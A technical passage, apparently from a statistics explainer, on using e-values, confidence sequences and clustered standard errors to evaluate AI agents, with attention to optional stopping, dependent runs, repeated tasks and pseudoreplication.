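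Testing infinitely many candidates does not multiply the opportunities for error here, as multiple testing normally does, because only one candidate is the true mean and discarding any other is not an error. The confidence sequence is wrong only if the evaluator discards the true mean, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of this to 5% over the whole evaluation.

For example, the evaluator can spread the wealth for each candidate evenly over all possible success rates from 0 to 100%. The interval then runs from 0.51 to 0.96 after 20 successes in 25 tasks, and from 0.65 to 0.91 after 80 successes in 100 tasks. An ordinary 95% interval, which doesn't allow for optional stopping, runs from 0.72 to 0.88 for the same 100 tasks, so the confidence sequence is about 60% wider.

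Waudby-Smith and Ramdas shrink their bets as data accumulate, because the candidate means not yet ruled out move closer to the true mean, and only small bets can make money against a candidate that is nearly right. For each candidate, they divide the wealth between bets that the true mean is higher and bets that it is lower. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were about as wide as those from older methods when the data were fair coin flips, but much narrower when the data were skewed scores that varied little. The evaluator doesn't need to know the variance in advance to get these narrower intervals.

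### Testing across runs and inside one run

In the examples so far, each completed run supplies one observation, and the null hypothesis concerns the agent's average performance. Evaluators already use e-values in this way for several kinds of AI system. Li and colleagues compute confidence sequences across poker hands, so others can recheck a published claim without playing new games. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) tests whether candidate settings of an AI system, such as the randomness of its outputs, keep its average error below a limit. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) covers models that read charts of market prices. Its protocol combines the results of each episode into one score, bets on these scores with a learned λ between −1 and 1, and lets the evaluator stop even if only because the budget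 has run out.

Sequential testing can also be used within a single run, with the agent's successive steps as the observations, to predict whether the run will fail. An operator who could tell early could avoid running the remaining steps. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. Its null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false positive means abandoning a run that would have succeeded.

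E-valuator starts from the scores of a *verifier*, a model that rates the run after each step. In some of the experiments, the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the probability of success from the steps so far. Stopping every run that scores below 1% can stop many runs that would have succeeded, even if the scores are accurate probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs score 0.005 and the other 1% score 0.5. About 1% of all runs would succeed, and the rule would stop about half of these because they have the low score.

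To avoid this, E-valuator needs *calibration runs*, which are completed runs with verifier scores and known outcomes. It uses them in two steps.

1. On one half of the calibration runs, it learns to predict success from all the scores up to a given step. It converts this prediction into a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scores are in failing runs with how probable they are in successful ones.
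2. On the successful runs in the other half, it records the highest ratio that each run ever reached. It then sets the alarm threshold high enough that few successful runs should exceed it.

If the likelihood ratio were exact, it would be an e-process and 1/α would be a valid threshold without the second step. But the ratio is only an estimate, so its expected value under the null hypothesis may exceed 1. The guarantee therefore comes from the calibrated threshold. The likelihood ratio is still a good statistic to monitor because, according to e-value theory, the exact ratio grows faster in failing runs than any other e-process.

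With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, the method keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. For α = δ = 0.05, the second step needs at least 59 successful runs. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to nine tenths of the target rate and δ to the remaining tenth. For a 5% target, the second step alone then needs at least 116 successful runs. With fewer successful runs than the minimum, the threshold becomes infinite and the method never stops a run.

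The scores within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method treats the whole sequence as one observation. But the successful calibration runs must be independent draws from the same distribution as the successful runs the operator will monitor, so a new agent, verifier or mix of tasks requires new calibration runs. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failing runs the method misses.

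Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three mathematics datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro), using two tool-calling agents and one step-by-step reasoning model. Its measured false alarm rate stayed within the target on all six. With a slightly more permissive, randomized version of the standard 1/α threshold, the rate exceeded the target on four of them, which confirms that an estimated e-process can't be treated as a real one. Here are the results on HotpotQA with a target of 40%.

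| Method | False alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio with the randomized 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last method also has a valid threshold, but it catches less than half as many failing runs as E-valuator. This supports using the likelihood ratio, although part of the difference arises because the last method raises far fewer false alarms than the target allows.

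The savings were modest. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the questions at random would save about as much and leave an accuracy of 48%. In the best case that Sadhuka and colleagues report, the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Random skipping would keep 80%. The verifiers were probably a large part of the reason. Given one successful and one failing run, they scored the successful one higher only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

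Stopping runs early also changes what a benchmark score measures. If an evaluator counts the stopped runs as failures, the score measures the success rate of the agent and its monitor together, and any e-value computed across those runs tests that rate.

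## Which independence assumptions does an e-value need?

An e-process needs less than full independence. Its bets are fair as long as the *conditional mean*, the expected next observation given everything seen so far, never exceeds the value in the null hypothesis. If X_t is the observation from task t and m is the null value, the condition is

E[X_t | everything seen before task t] ≤ m for every t.

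To see why this is enough, suppose that the wealth before task t is W and the evaluator has chosen a positive bet λ. The expected wealth after the task is

W × (1 + λ(E[X_t | past] − m)),

which is at most W. Expected wealth therefore never rises, whatever happened earlier, and the proof of Ville's inequality works unchanged. In Ramdas and Wang's rules for testing by betting, this is the only constraint on the skeptic: each bet must be an e-value given the earlier observations. "The past" means all the information that the evaluator uses to choose bets, pick tasks or decide when to stop, which may be more than the earlier scores.

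The observations can depend on each other and come from different distributions. For example, an evaluator might compare two equally good agents on easy tasks, where they nearly always tie, and then on hard ones. The paired differences vary much more on the hard tasks, but their conditional mean stays at zero. The evaluator may even choose the next kind of task after looking at the results, provided the new agent is no better on any kind.

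Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tried to make their own method fail with data of this sort. They began with several hundred or thousand scores clustered around 0.5 (variance 0.012) and then switched to scores of 0 or 1 with the same mean (variance 0.25). The confidence sequence shrank quickly at first and more slowly after the switch, but the change in variance did not affect its guarantee.

Some other methods do need independence. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, point out that Gaffke's interval, previously among the narrowest for bounded scores, is not valid under the conditional-mean condition alone. Their betting interval is valid under that condition, and for independent scores from one distribution, its width approaches that of an ordinary interval as the sample grows. The weaker assumption therefore need not reduce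 precision, although their interval requires a sample size fixed in advance.

### Why the overall mean is not enough

Chettupalli and Dingari show with a simple example that the null hypothesis "the new agent is no better on average" is too weak for an e-value. Suppose the new agent wins every task if a single fair coin flip lands heads and loses every task if it lands tails. Each paired difference is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its overall mean is zero. With the constant bet of λ = 0.5 from the previous section, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.25 and each loss by 0.75.

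| Tasks | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 0.24 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 0.06 | 4.68 |
| 14 | 22.7 | 0.02 | 11.4 |

If the coin lands heads, the wealth passes 20 after 14 tasks, so the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis with probability 1/2 instead of at most 0.05. Only the first bet is fair, because its result shows how the coin landed, and from then on the conditional mean of the paired difference is +1 or −1.

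Whether this rejection is a mistake depends on the claim. The coin could represent which of two model versions a provider serves that day. If it lands heads, the new agent is better as served. Chettupalli and Dingari treat conditions that stay fixed for a whole evaluation as part of the past from the start, so their certificate covers only the agent as the provider served it at the time. An evaluator making a claim about both versions has only one relevant observation, the coin flip, however many tasks the agents attempt.

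A less extreme coin can also make the test fail. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a skill raised or lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points for a whole evaluation, with equal probability. Their recommended betting test admitted the skill 22.2% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when the change was 10 points. A single t-test on a fixed number of tasks also failed, admitting the skill 17.8% and 40.1% of the time, so switching to a test without optional stopping would not have solved the problem.

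### A certificate for pipelines of dependent agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies pipelines in which several agents work on one mission. Multiplying the agents' success rates, the usual way to estimate a pipeline's reliability, assumes that the agents fail independently. The paper's experiments contradict this assumption for agents that share a model. Its anytime-valid certificate avoids the multiplication by scoring the pipeline as a whole. After each run, the operator records y = 1 if the mission succeeded and y = 0 if it failed, and bets that the success rate is above some minimum p₀. The pipeline earns the certificate when the wealth from these bets reaches 1/α.

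Bhardwaj and colleagues write that this certificate "requires no independence assumption at all". Their null hypothesis is

E[y_r | earlier outcomes] ≤ p₀ for every mission r,

which is the conditional-mean condition again. The claim is clearly right about agents within one mission. They may fail together in any pattern, because the test uses only the outcome of the whole mission. Outcomes of different missions may also depend on each other, but only in ways that never raise the next mission's success probability above p₀.

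In the paper's version of the coin example, either every mission succeeds or every mission fails. With p₀ = 0.5 and λ = 1, eight successes bring the wealth to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, so the pipeline receives a certificate with probability 1/2. This does not contradict the theorem, because the stream violates the null hypothesis from the second mission onward, even though its overall success rate is exactly p₀. In effect, Bhardwaj and colleagues build the restriction on dependence into the null hypothesis instead of assuming it separately.

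That move limits what a certificate means. Under the null hypothesis, the success probability of every mission, given the missions before it, is at most p₀. Rejecting it therefore supports only the claim that this probability exceeded p₀ for at least one mission. Concluding that the pipeline's average reliability is above p₀ requires a further assumption, such as that each mission is a fresh draw from the same supply and nothing carries over between missions. The certificate is also permanent, like any rejection by an e-process, and a customer could easily mistake it for a statement about how reliable the pipeline is now. In one check of the software, it stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures.

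Bhardwaj and colleagues also argue that shared shocks are harmless if they make the pipeline less reliable, because they can only lower the success probability. This is true if the undisturbed success rate is no higher than p₀. Suppose a pipeline completes 90% of its missions on normal days and 50% on the half of days when its provider is overloaded, for an average of 70%. After ten successes in a row on one day, that day is almost certainly normal, so the next mission succeeds with a probability of about 90%. A test against p₀ = 0.9 is safe, but a test against p₀ = 0.7 that runs within a single day is not, even though 70% is the pipeline's true average.

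The paper's simulation generated 8,000 streams of 500 independent missions with a true success rate of exactly p₀ = 0.8 and tried six bet sizes. At most 4.7% of the streams received a false certificate. This result confirms that the software calculates wealth correctly, but it provides no evidence about dependent missions.

### What breaks the condition in agent evaluations

Chettupalli and Dingari's registry test has two arms, one with the skill and one without. They simulated how the false positive rate changes when an evaluator departs from the intended design. In these simulations, the skill is useless and the target false positive rate is 5%. Each rate comes from 20,000 simulated evaluations.

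| Departure from the design | Betting test | One t-test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Model changes during the test, both arms | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Model changes during the test, skill arm only | 15.5% | 7.3% |
| Strong effects shared by blocks of ten tasks | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| 5% of tasks are repeats | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 20% of tasks are repeats | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| 5% of the skill arm's losses dropped | 3.7% | 6.4% |
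| 20% of the skill arm's losses dropped | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The betting test's false positive rate was only 2.9% under independence, so it stayed at or below 5.1% under mild departures. The low starting rate leaves a useful margin, but Ville's inequality no longer guarantees it once independence fails.

The worst results came from reusing stored baselines. To save half the runs, the evaluator compares new runs with the skill to the agent's scores without it from an earlier date. In the simulation, the provider had since improved the model, enough to raise the success rate on a given task from, say, 34% to 46%. The skill had no effect, but the tests admitted it 65% to 99% of the time, including 65% for a single t-test and 66% for the recommended betting test. The tests correctly detected that the newer runs were better, but the improvement came from the model rather than the skill. More data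 makes this error more likely, because the difference is real.

**Drift.** A change in the model is usually harmless if both arms run at the same time. It may shift both success rates, but the expected paired difference stays at zero as long as the skill remains useless, which is why the rate in the table hardly moved when the model changed in both arms. Pairing no longer protects the test if a new model version can use the skill, as might happen. A test of a single agent against a fixed success rate has no second arm to cancel the drift.

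**Order of completion.** Chettupalli and Dingari require the evaluator to count results in the order of the tasks, not the order runs finish. Suppose an evaluator starts 40 tasks at once with an agent that solves half of all tasks. Successful runs take five minutes, while failed runs continue until a 30-minute limit. All the successes arrive before any failure, and the first 14 bring the wealth above 20. The agent has at least 14 successes 98% of the time, so the evaluator almost always rejects a true null hypothesis. To prevent this, the evaluator has to hold the result of task 15 until tasks 1 to 14 have finished, which can delay the decision when an early run is slow.

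Even then, the evaluator may see finished results before the test counts them. Suppose they look at the first result of an agent that succeeds half the time, count it if it is a success, and stop without counting it if it is a failure. The wealth ends at 1.25 or 1, for an average of 1.125. This is above the limit of 1, so the final wealth is not an e-value. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%, because stopping early can only shorten its path. But anyone who multiplies the final wealth into a later test carries the excess into that test. Using the early look to choose λ would be worse, because the evaluator could bet only on successes.

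Choe and Ramdas (2025) measured a similar effect in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. They tested whether a sequence of zeros and ones was random, using an e-process computed from summaries of the data. This e-process is valid for stopping rules that use only those summaries. When they stopped after five consecutive zeros in the raw data, the average e-value over 10,000 simulations was 1.33, even though the null hypothesis was true.

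**Caches and memory.** If a provider returns a stored answer to a repeated request, the test counts one result twice. With λ = 0.5, the average wealth after the two counts is 1.06, as in the second row of the coin table. An agent's memory can have wider effects, because one lucky discovery, saved as a note, may raise the scores on many later tasks. Repeated runs on the same task can create the same kind of dependence even without a cache or memory.

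**Exclusions.** Evaluators often discard runs that crashed for technical reasons. If they discard every tenth failure of an agent that succeeds half the time, its apparent success rate rises to 52.6%. The rule for discarding runs therefore must not depend on the arm or the outcome. In one of Chettupalli and Dingari's live tests, rate-limit errors removed 230 of 294 pairs of runs. These errors occurred before the model gave any answer and affected both arms alike, so the test took longer but remained valid. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a more serious problem, because one provider returned no usable output for 1,365 of 2,000 missions. Nearly all of these responses were empty, and a model that returns nothing might well have failed the mission anyway. They therefore treat the remaining 635 missions as descriptive only.

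### When to multiply e-values and when to average them

An evaluator may have several e-values for the same null hypothesis, perhaps from different benchmarks, scoring rules or teams. Multiplying them is valid if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. For two e-values,

E[e₁ × e₂] = E[e₁ × E[e₂ | e₁]] ≤ E[e₁] ≤ 1.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) applies the same rule to build an e-process, multiplying the evidence from each round given the data so far. If a second team continues from the first team's wealth, the rule requires that the null hypothesis still hold given the first team's results.

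If the e-values may depend on each other, the evaluator can average them instead. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so it is at most 1 under any dependence.

For example, two e-values might each equal 6 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise under the null hypothesis, so each has an expected value of 1. They could come from two separate sets of new tasks, or from two scoring rules that are applied to the same runs and always agree.

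| | Separate tasks | Same runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the product | 1 | 6 |
| Probability that the product reaches 20 | 2.8% | 16.7% |
| Expected value of the average | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the average reaches 20 | 0% | 0% |

If both e-values are 6, their product is 36, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. This rejection is valid if the e-values come from separate tasks, but if they come from the same runs, multiplying them counts the same evidence twice and raises the false positive rate to more than three times the target. Averaging is valid in either case, but it gives 6, which is not enough to reject.

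Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that when the dependence between e-values is unknown, no valid rule that treats them alike can give a result greater than both 1 and their average. They construct a case in which such a rule would fail. Suppose that a rule turns 30 and 10, whose average is 20, into 25. Two e-values could be 30 and 10, in random order, with probability 1/20, and both zero otherwise. Each has an expected value of 20 × 1/20 = 1, so both are valid. But the combined value has an expected value of at least 25 × 1/20 = 1.25, so it is not an e-value.

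According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), e-values are easy to combine under arbitrary dependence, whereas p-values are easy to combine when independent and hard to combine under arbitrary dependence. Averaging e-values can still give much weaker evidence than multiplying them. For example, ten e-values of 6 have an average of 6 and a product of about 60 million.

Choe and Ramdas show that the average of two e-processes is an e-process if both are valid for stopping rules that use the same information. Otherwise, the average may be an e-value at every sample size fixed in advance but not when the evaluator stops early. They solve this by shrinking an e-process before averaging it. One such adjustment, which Chettupalli and Dingari use in their simulations, replaces the wealth with √M − 1, where M is the highest wealth so far. An adjusted e-value of 20 therefore requires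 the wealth to have reached 441.

An evaluator can also average the multipliers within each group of related results and multiply the averages across groups. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* uses episode scores for this reason, since results within an episode may depend on each other. With a fixed λ, averaging the multipliers within an episode is the same as betting on the episode's mean score, so three successes from one episode multiply the wealth by 1.25 instead of 1.25³ ≈ 1.95. Using one e-value per block of results also works. Shuffling the results does not restore validity, because wins decided by a single coin flip are just as dependent in any order. With episode scores, the episodes themselves must still satisfy the conditional-mean condition.

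## Why do repeated runs on the same tasks break the test?

Bets in an e-process are fair only if, whatever the earlier results were, the expected value of the next result is no higher than the null value. Repeated runs on one task violate this condition because the first runs show how hard the task is. As Anthropic points out, each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. A task the agent has just solved is probably one of the easier ones, so the agent will probably solve it again.

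For example, suppose that an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks in a population and 10% of the time on the other half. Its mean success rate is 50%, so the null hypothesis that the mean is at most 50% is true. The first run on a newly drawn task succeeds with probability 0.5, and a bet on it is fair. If it succeeds, the task is an easy one with probability 0.9, so the second run succeeds with probability

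0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

With λ = 0.5, the bet on the second run now multiplies the wealth by 1.16 on average after a success and by 0.84 after a failure. The gains outweigh the losses on average because the favorable bets come when the wealth is already higher.

In this example, runs on a given task are independent, like flips of one biased coin. But the null hypothesis is about the whole population of tasks, so a second run on the same task partly repeats the evidence from the first.

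### Tasks that an agent always or never solves

The effect of repeated runs on the test is easiest to calculate if the agent always solves half the tasks in the population and never solves the other half. The null hypothesis of 0.5 is again true. The evaluator draws tasks at random, runs each one five times, and bets on every run with λ = 0.5.

A solvable task multiplies the wealth by 1.25⁵ = 3.05 and an unsolvable one by 0.75⁵ = 0.24. The average is (3.05 + 0.24)/2, or about 1.645. Each task is an independent draw, so the expected wealth after ten tasks is

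1.645¹⁰ ≈ 145,

although an e-value may not exceed an average of 1. Nearly half of this figure comes from a single lucky outcome. With probability 1/1,024, all ten tasks are solvable and the wealth reaches about 70,000. If five tasks are solvable and five are not, it ends at 0.2.

We therefore have to calculate the false positive rate separately. Wealth rises only during solvable tasks, so it can first reach 20 within ten tasks in only four ways.

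| Tasks so far | Solvable | Unsolvable | Sequences that first reach 20 here | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 of 32 | 9.4% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 9 of 256 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 37 of 1,024 | 3.6% |

Together these come to 29%, instead of at most 5%. With unlimited tasks, the rate would rise to about one half.

In the first row, three solvable tasks in a row are no more surprising than three heads in a row, but the evaluator counts them as 15 successes and reaches a wealth of 28. Betting once per task would have given a wealth of 1.95.

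The problem remains if the evaluator changes the order of the runs or makes a smaller bet. Running all ten tasks once before repeating any leaves the average final wealth at 145, because the final wealth is still the product of the same 50 multipliers. Halving the bet to λ = 0.25 lowers the average to 4.3. The problem gets much worse with more runs per task. With λ = 0.5, the average wealth after ten tasks is 1 with one run each, 1.8 with two, 145 with five and about 5 million with ten.

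Real agents can come fairly close to this extreme. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of the tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight.

### Tasks of intermediate difficulty

On a task with success rate p, k runs multiply the wealth by an average of

(1 + λ(p − m))^k.

With one run per task, the average of this expression over the population is 1 whenever the mean success rate equals m, however much the tasks differ. With two or more, the easy tasks add more than the hard ones take away. For small bets, the excess per task is roughly

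k(k − 1)/2 × λ² × variance of p between tasks.

The first factor is the number of pairs of runs on the same task. This number grows faster than the number of runs (five runs form ten pairs), so a few extra runs do a lot of harm.

A convenient measure of how much the tasks differ is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which was 0.71 for agent A:

ρ = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of one task).

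ρ is also the correlation between two runs on the same randomly drawn task. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard, and 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) stresses that ρ depends on both the benchmark and the agent, because a wider range of task difficulty raises it and less consistent agent behavior lowers it.

Here is how the test behaves for five populations, each with a mean success rate of 50%. The evaluator uses ten tasks with five runs each, sets λ = 0.5, and checks the wealth after every task.

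| Success rates in the population | ρ | Average wealth after ten tasks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 70% on half, 30% on half | 0.16 | 2.6 | 4.0% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.33 | 6.9 | 8.7% |
| 90% on half, 10% on half | 0.64 | 31 | 17.5% |
| 100% on half, 0% on half | 1 | 145 | 29.0% |

The 4.0% in the second row is below 5% only because ten tasks give the wealth little time to reach 20. It is already five times the rate for tasks of equal difficulty, and with unlimited tasks it would rise to between 8% and 16%.

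Making the agent more consistent can make the problem worse, for example when an evaluator lowers the model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its output. Miller gives an example with true/false questions, where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the normal temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In the table above, the evaluator moves from the third row to the last.

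Repeated runs are less of a problem in comparisons between two agents. If the new agent is no better than the old one on any task, and the runs are independent given the task, the expected paired difference never exceeds zero, so the evaluator can repeat tasks freely without raising the false positive rate above 5%. But rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that the new agent is better on at least one task. The weaker null hypothesis, that the new agent is no better on average, allows it to be better on some tasks and worse on others, and repeated runs can again break the test. If an agent always beats its rival on half the tasks and always loses on the other half, the average wealth is again 145.

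### How much information do repeated runs carry?

The intraclass correlation also shows how much repeated runs contribute to an ordinary test. Suppose that single-run scores have variance σ² and the evaluator runs n tasks k times each. If all nk runs were independent, their mean would have variance σ²/(nk). Runs on the same task have a covariance of ρσ², and adding this up over all pairs gives

variance of the mean = σ²/(nk) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

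The last factor, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this formula for paired differences. When two agents are compared, ρ is the share of the variance of the *differences* between their scores that lies between tasks. This can be much lower than the share for either agent's own scores.

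With 100 tasks, five runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 500 runs carry about as much information as 167 independent runs.

| Runs per task | Total runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 5 | 500 | 3 | 167 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50.5 | 198 |

The last column can never exceed 200, because repeated runs of a task are never worth more than 1/ρ independent runs, which here is two. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes the same limit for models that rate one item many times.

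Ignoring the design effect is a serious error even without optional stopping. If the agent's true mean is 50%, the standard error for 500 runs is 2.2 percentage points if the runs are independent, but 3.9 if ρ = 0.5. An evaluator who uses the smaller figure in a single two-sided 5% test when ρ = 0.5 will reject a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time.

### Clustered standard errors

For a test with a fixed sample, the standard repair is the *clustered standard error*. Miller brought it from the social sciences to language model evaluations in 2024. The original purpose was to handle related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text, but the formula works equally well if each cluster is a task and its members are runs. It starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds the products of deviations within each cluster:

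clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

Here N is the total number of runs, s̄ is their mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs on the same task. If scores on a task tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out.

Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without the correction. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the correction increased the standard error by just 10%.

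With few tasks, the formula tends to underestimate the standard error. For agent A's fifteen runs on five tasks, it gives 0.177, while the five task means give 0.194.

The function `cluster_ci` in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) estimates, without a formula, how much the mean would vary with a different selection of tasks. It repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, from the evaluator's own results and recalculates the mean each time. Each cluster contains all runs on a task, so resampling preserves the correlation between them.

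Averaging the runs first is often simpler. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran two coding agents three times on each task with each of three sets of tools. They averaged the three runs into one score per task and compared the tool sets using paired differences. "The unit of inference is the task, not the seed," they write, where a seed is one of the three runs. On their 100 software repair tasks, this gave 100 observations per comparison instead of 300.

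Clustered standard errors correct for repeated runs but not for optional stopping.

### Pseudoreplication

Statisticians and biologists call this error *pseudoreplication*, a term from a 1984 paper by the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. For example, an ecologist who adds fertilizer to one pond and takes 50 water samples from it has studied only one treated pond. The samples provide a precise measure of conditions in that pond but little evidence about how fertilizer affects ponds in general.

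One experiment in *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) had only three suitable tasks. Running four models on each would have produced a nominal sample of 12, but Corll declined to count it that way because runs on the same task share its structure and difficulty. More runs would have increased the apparent sample size without adding independent evidence. Corll recommends that every agent study state its *unit of inference*, the item it counts as one observation.

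A sequential test does not protect against pseudoreplication. In *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)*, Ankargren, Frånberg and Schultzberg (2023) describe the same problem in product experiments at Spotify, where users are comparable to tasks and each user is measured again every day. They simulated group-sequential tests that treated up to 20 measurements per user as independent observations. The false positive rate stayed around 5% when a user's measurements were independent, but rose when they were correlated. The problem did not arise when experimenters counted each user once, after collecting a fixed set of measurements for that user.

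### Dependence that remains once the task is fixed

Runs can resemble each other for reasons other than shared difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, states an assumption that many analyses of repeated runs need: given the task, the runs are independent and have the same probability of success. Shared difficulty is compatible with this assumption because it creates no dependence among runs once the task is fixed. Zhao considers shared infrastructure and nearly deterministic output among runs launched together to be the most likely causes of violations.

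Suppose that an agent solves a task 60% of the time on most days, but never on the one day in six when its provider is overloaded. Its overall success rate on the task is 50%, and the results of two runs of the task on the same day have a correlation of 0.2. Five runs on one day therefore give only as much information about this success rate as 2.8 independent runs would. If overloads occur independently from day to day, five runs on five separate days are independent.

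Spreading runs over time therefore reduces the second kind of dependence but doesn't change the difficulty the runs share. For a claim about the task population, the five runs still cover only one task, even if they took place on different days.

Nearly deterministic output can be harder to notice than fully deterministic output. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that running the same evaluation of Llama 3.1 8B twice changed whether its answer was correct on 1.3% of questions, and moving the model to a different type of chip changed this on 2.7%. So repeated runs on one machine can make a model look more consistent than it is across the machines that might serve it.

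Zhao looked for this kind of dependence in runs published by the evaluation group METR, comparing pairs launched together with pairs launched at different times. The comparison showed no clear difference, but it would usually have missed a correlation of 0.1.

The right unit of inference depends on what the runs share. Averaging all runs on a task accounts for dependence caused by the task's difficulty or by a disturbance that affects only that task's runs. It does not help if the evaluator runs every task on the same overloaded day, because there is then only one observation to support a claim about performance across days.

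Agents that communicate also create this second kind of dependence. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) created groups of eight copies of one model that differed only in a private briefing. Some groups discussed a budget problem for 30 rounds, while others had the same briefings but no discussion. All the copies filled in a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, at the start and at the end. In both scenarios that Zheng and colleagues tried, the answers of the copies that had talked shifted about 0.18 points more per trait, on the questionnaire's rating scale, than those of the copies that had not.

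A larger average shift shows that the discussion changed the agents, but it does not by itself show how closely the answers within a group are correlated. Because agents in one group share the same discussion, Zheng and colleagues count each group as one observation. Their main comparison had eight groups with discussion and five without, so their test used 13 observations instead of the 104 individual agents.

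## How strongly do agent runs depend on one another in practice?

Published intraclass correlations for AI agents range from about 0.3 to above 0.9. Repeating a task a few times adds useful information about a task population when the correlation is near 0.3, but almost none when it is above 0.9.

### Measurements on agent benchmarks

The largest set of repeated runs comes from Bjarnason and colleagues. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings into twelve agents, and ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 runs in total. The swings of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points mentioned earlier are the gaps between each agent's best and worst run.

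These ranges describe noise on a fixed benchmark, but the same data can be used to estimate an intraclass correlation. DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym harness, averaged 34.4% over ten scores, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If every task had been equally hard for it, 500 independent results would have produced a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The real scores varied less because many tasks come out the same way every time. The ratio of the two variances, (1.5/2.1)², is about 0.5, so roughly half of the variance lies between runs of the same task and half between tasks, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.5. Ten scores give only a rough standard deviation, though, and a smooth distribution of task difficulties fitted to the agent's pass@5 and pass^5 suggests a correlation nearer 0.6. For a stronger agent, Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness, both methods give about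 0.7.

The correlation stayed below 1 when the temperature was set to zero, whereas it would reach 1 in Miller's true/false example. In one case the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The software that serves a model introduces tiny numerical differences, and an agent amplifies them because each step builds on the last. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of a task often diverge within the first few percent of their text.

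*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured the correlation directly with 64 runs per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and other tools. On the easiest of its three levels, the correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o with search and 0.77 for GPT-5 with search. On the hardest level, which has only 26 questions, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. Correlations on FRAMES, where a model must combine facts from several documents, ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

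The paper treats a high correlation as a sign of quality and advises trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. That seems too strict, because an evaluator could raise the correlation by adding trivial and impossible questions without making the agent more consistent. The paper also recommends a confidence interval that treats all runs as independent, although its own measurements show that they are not. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.77, the design effect is about 50, so the interval would be seven times too narrow for a claim about the task population.

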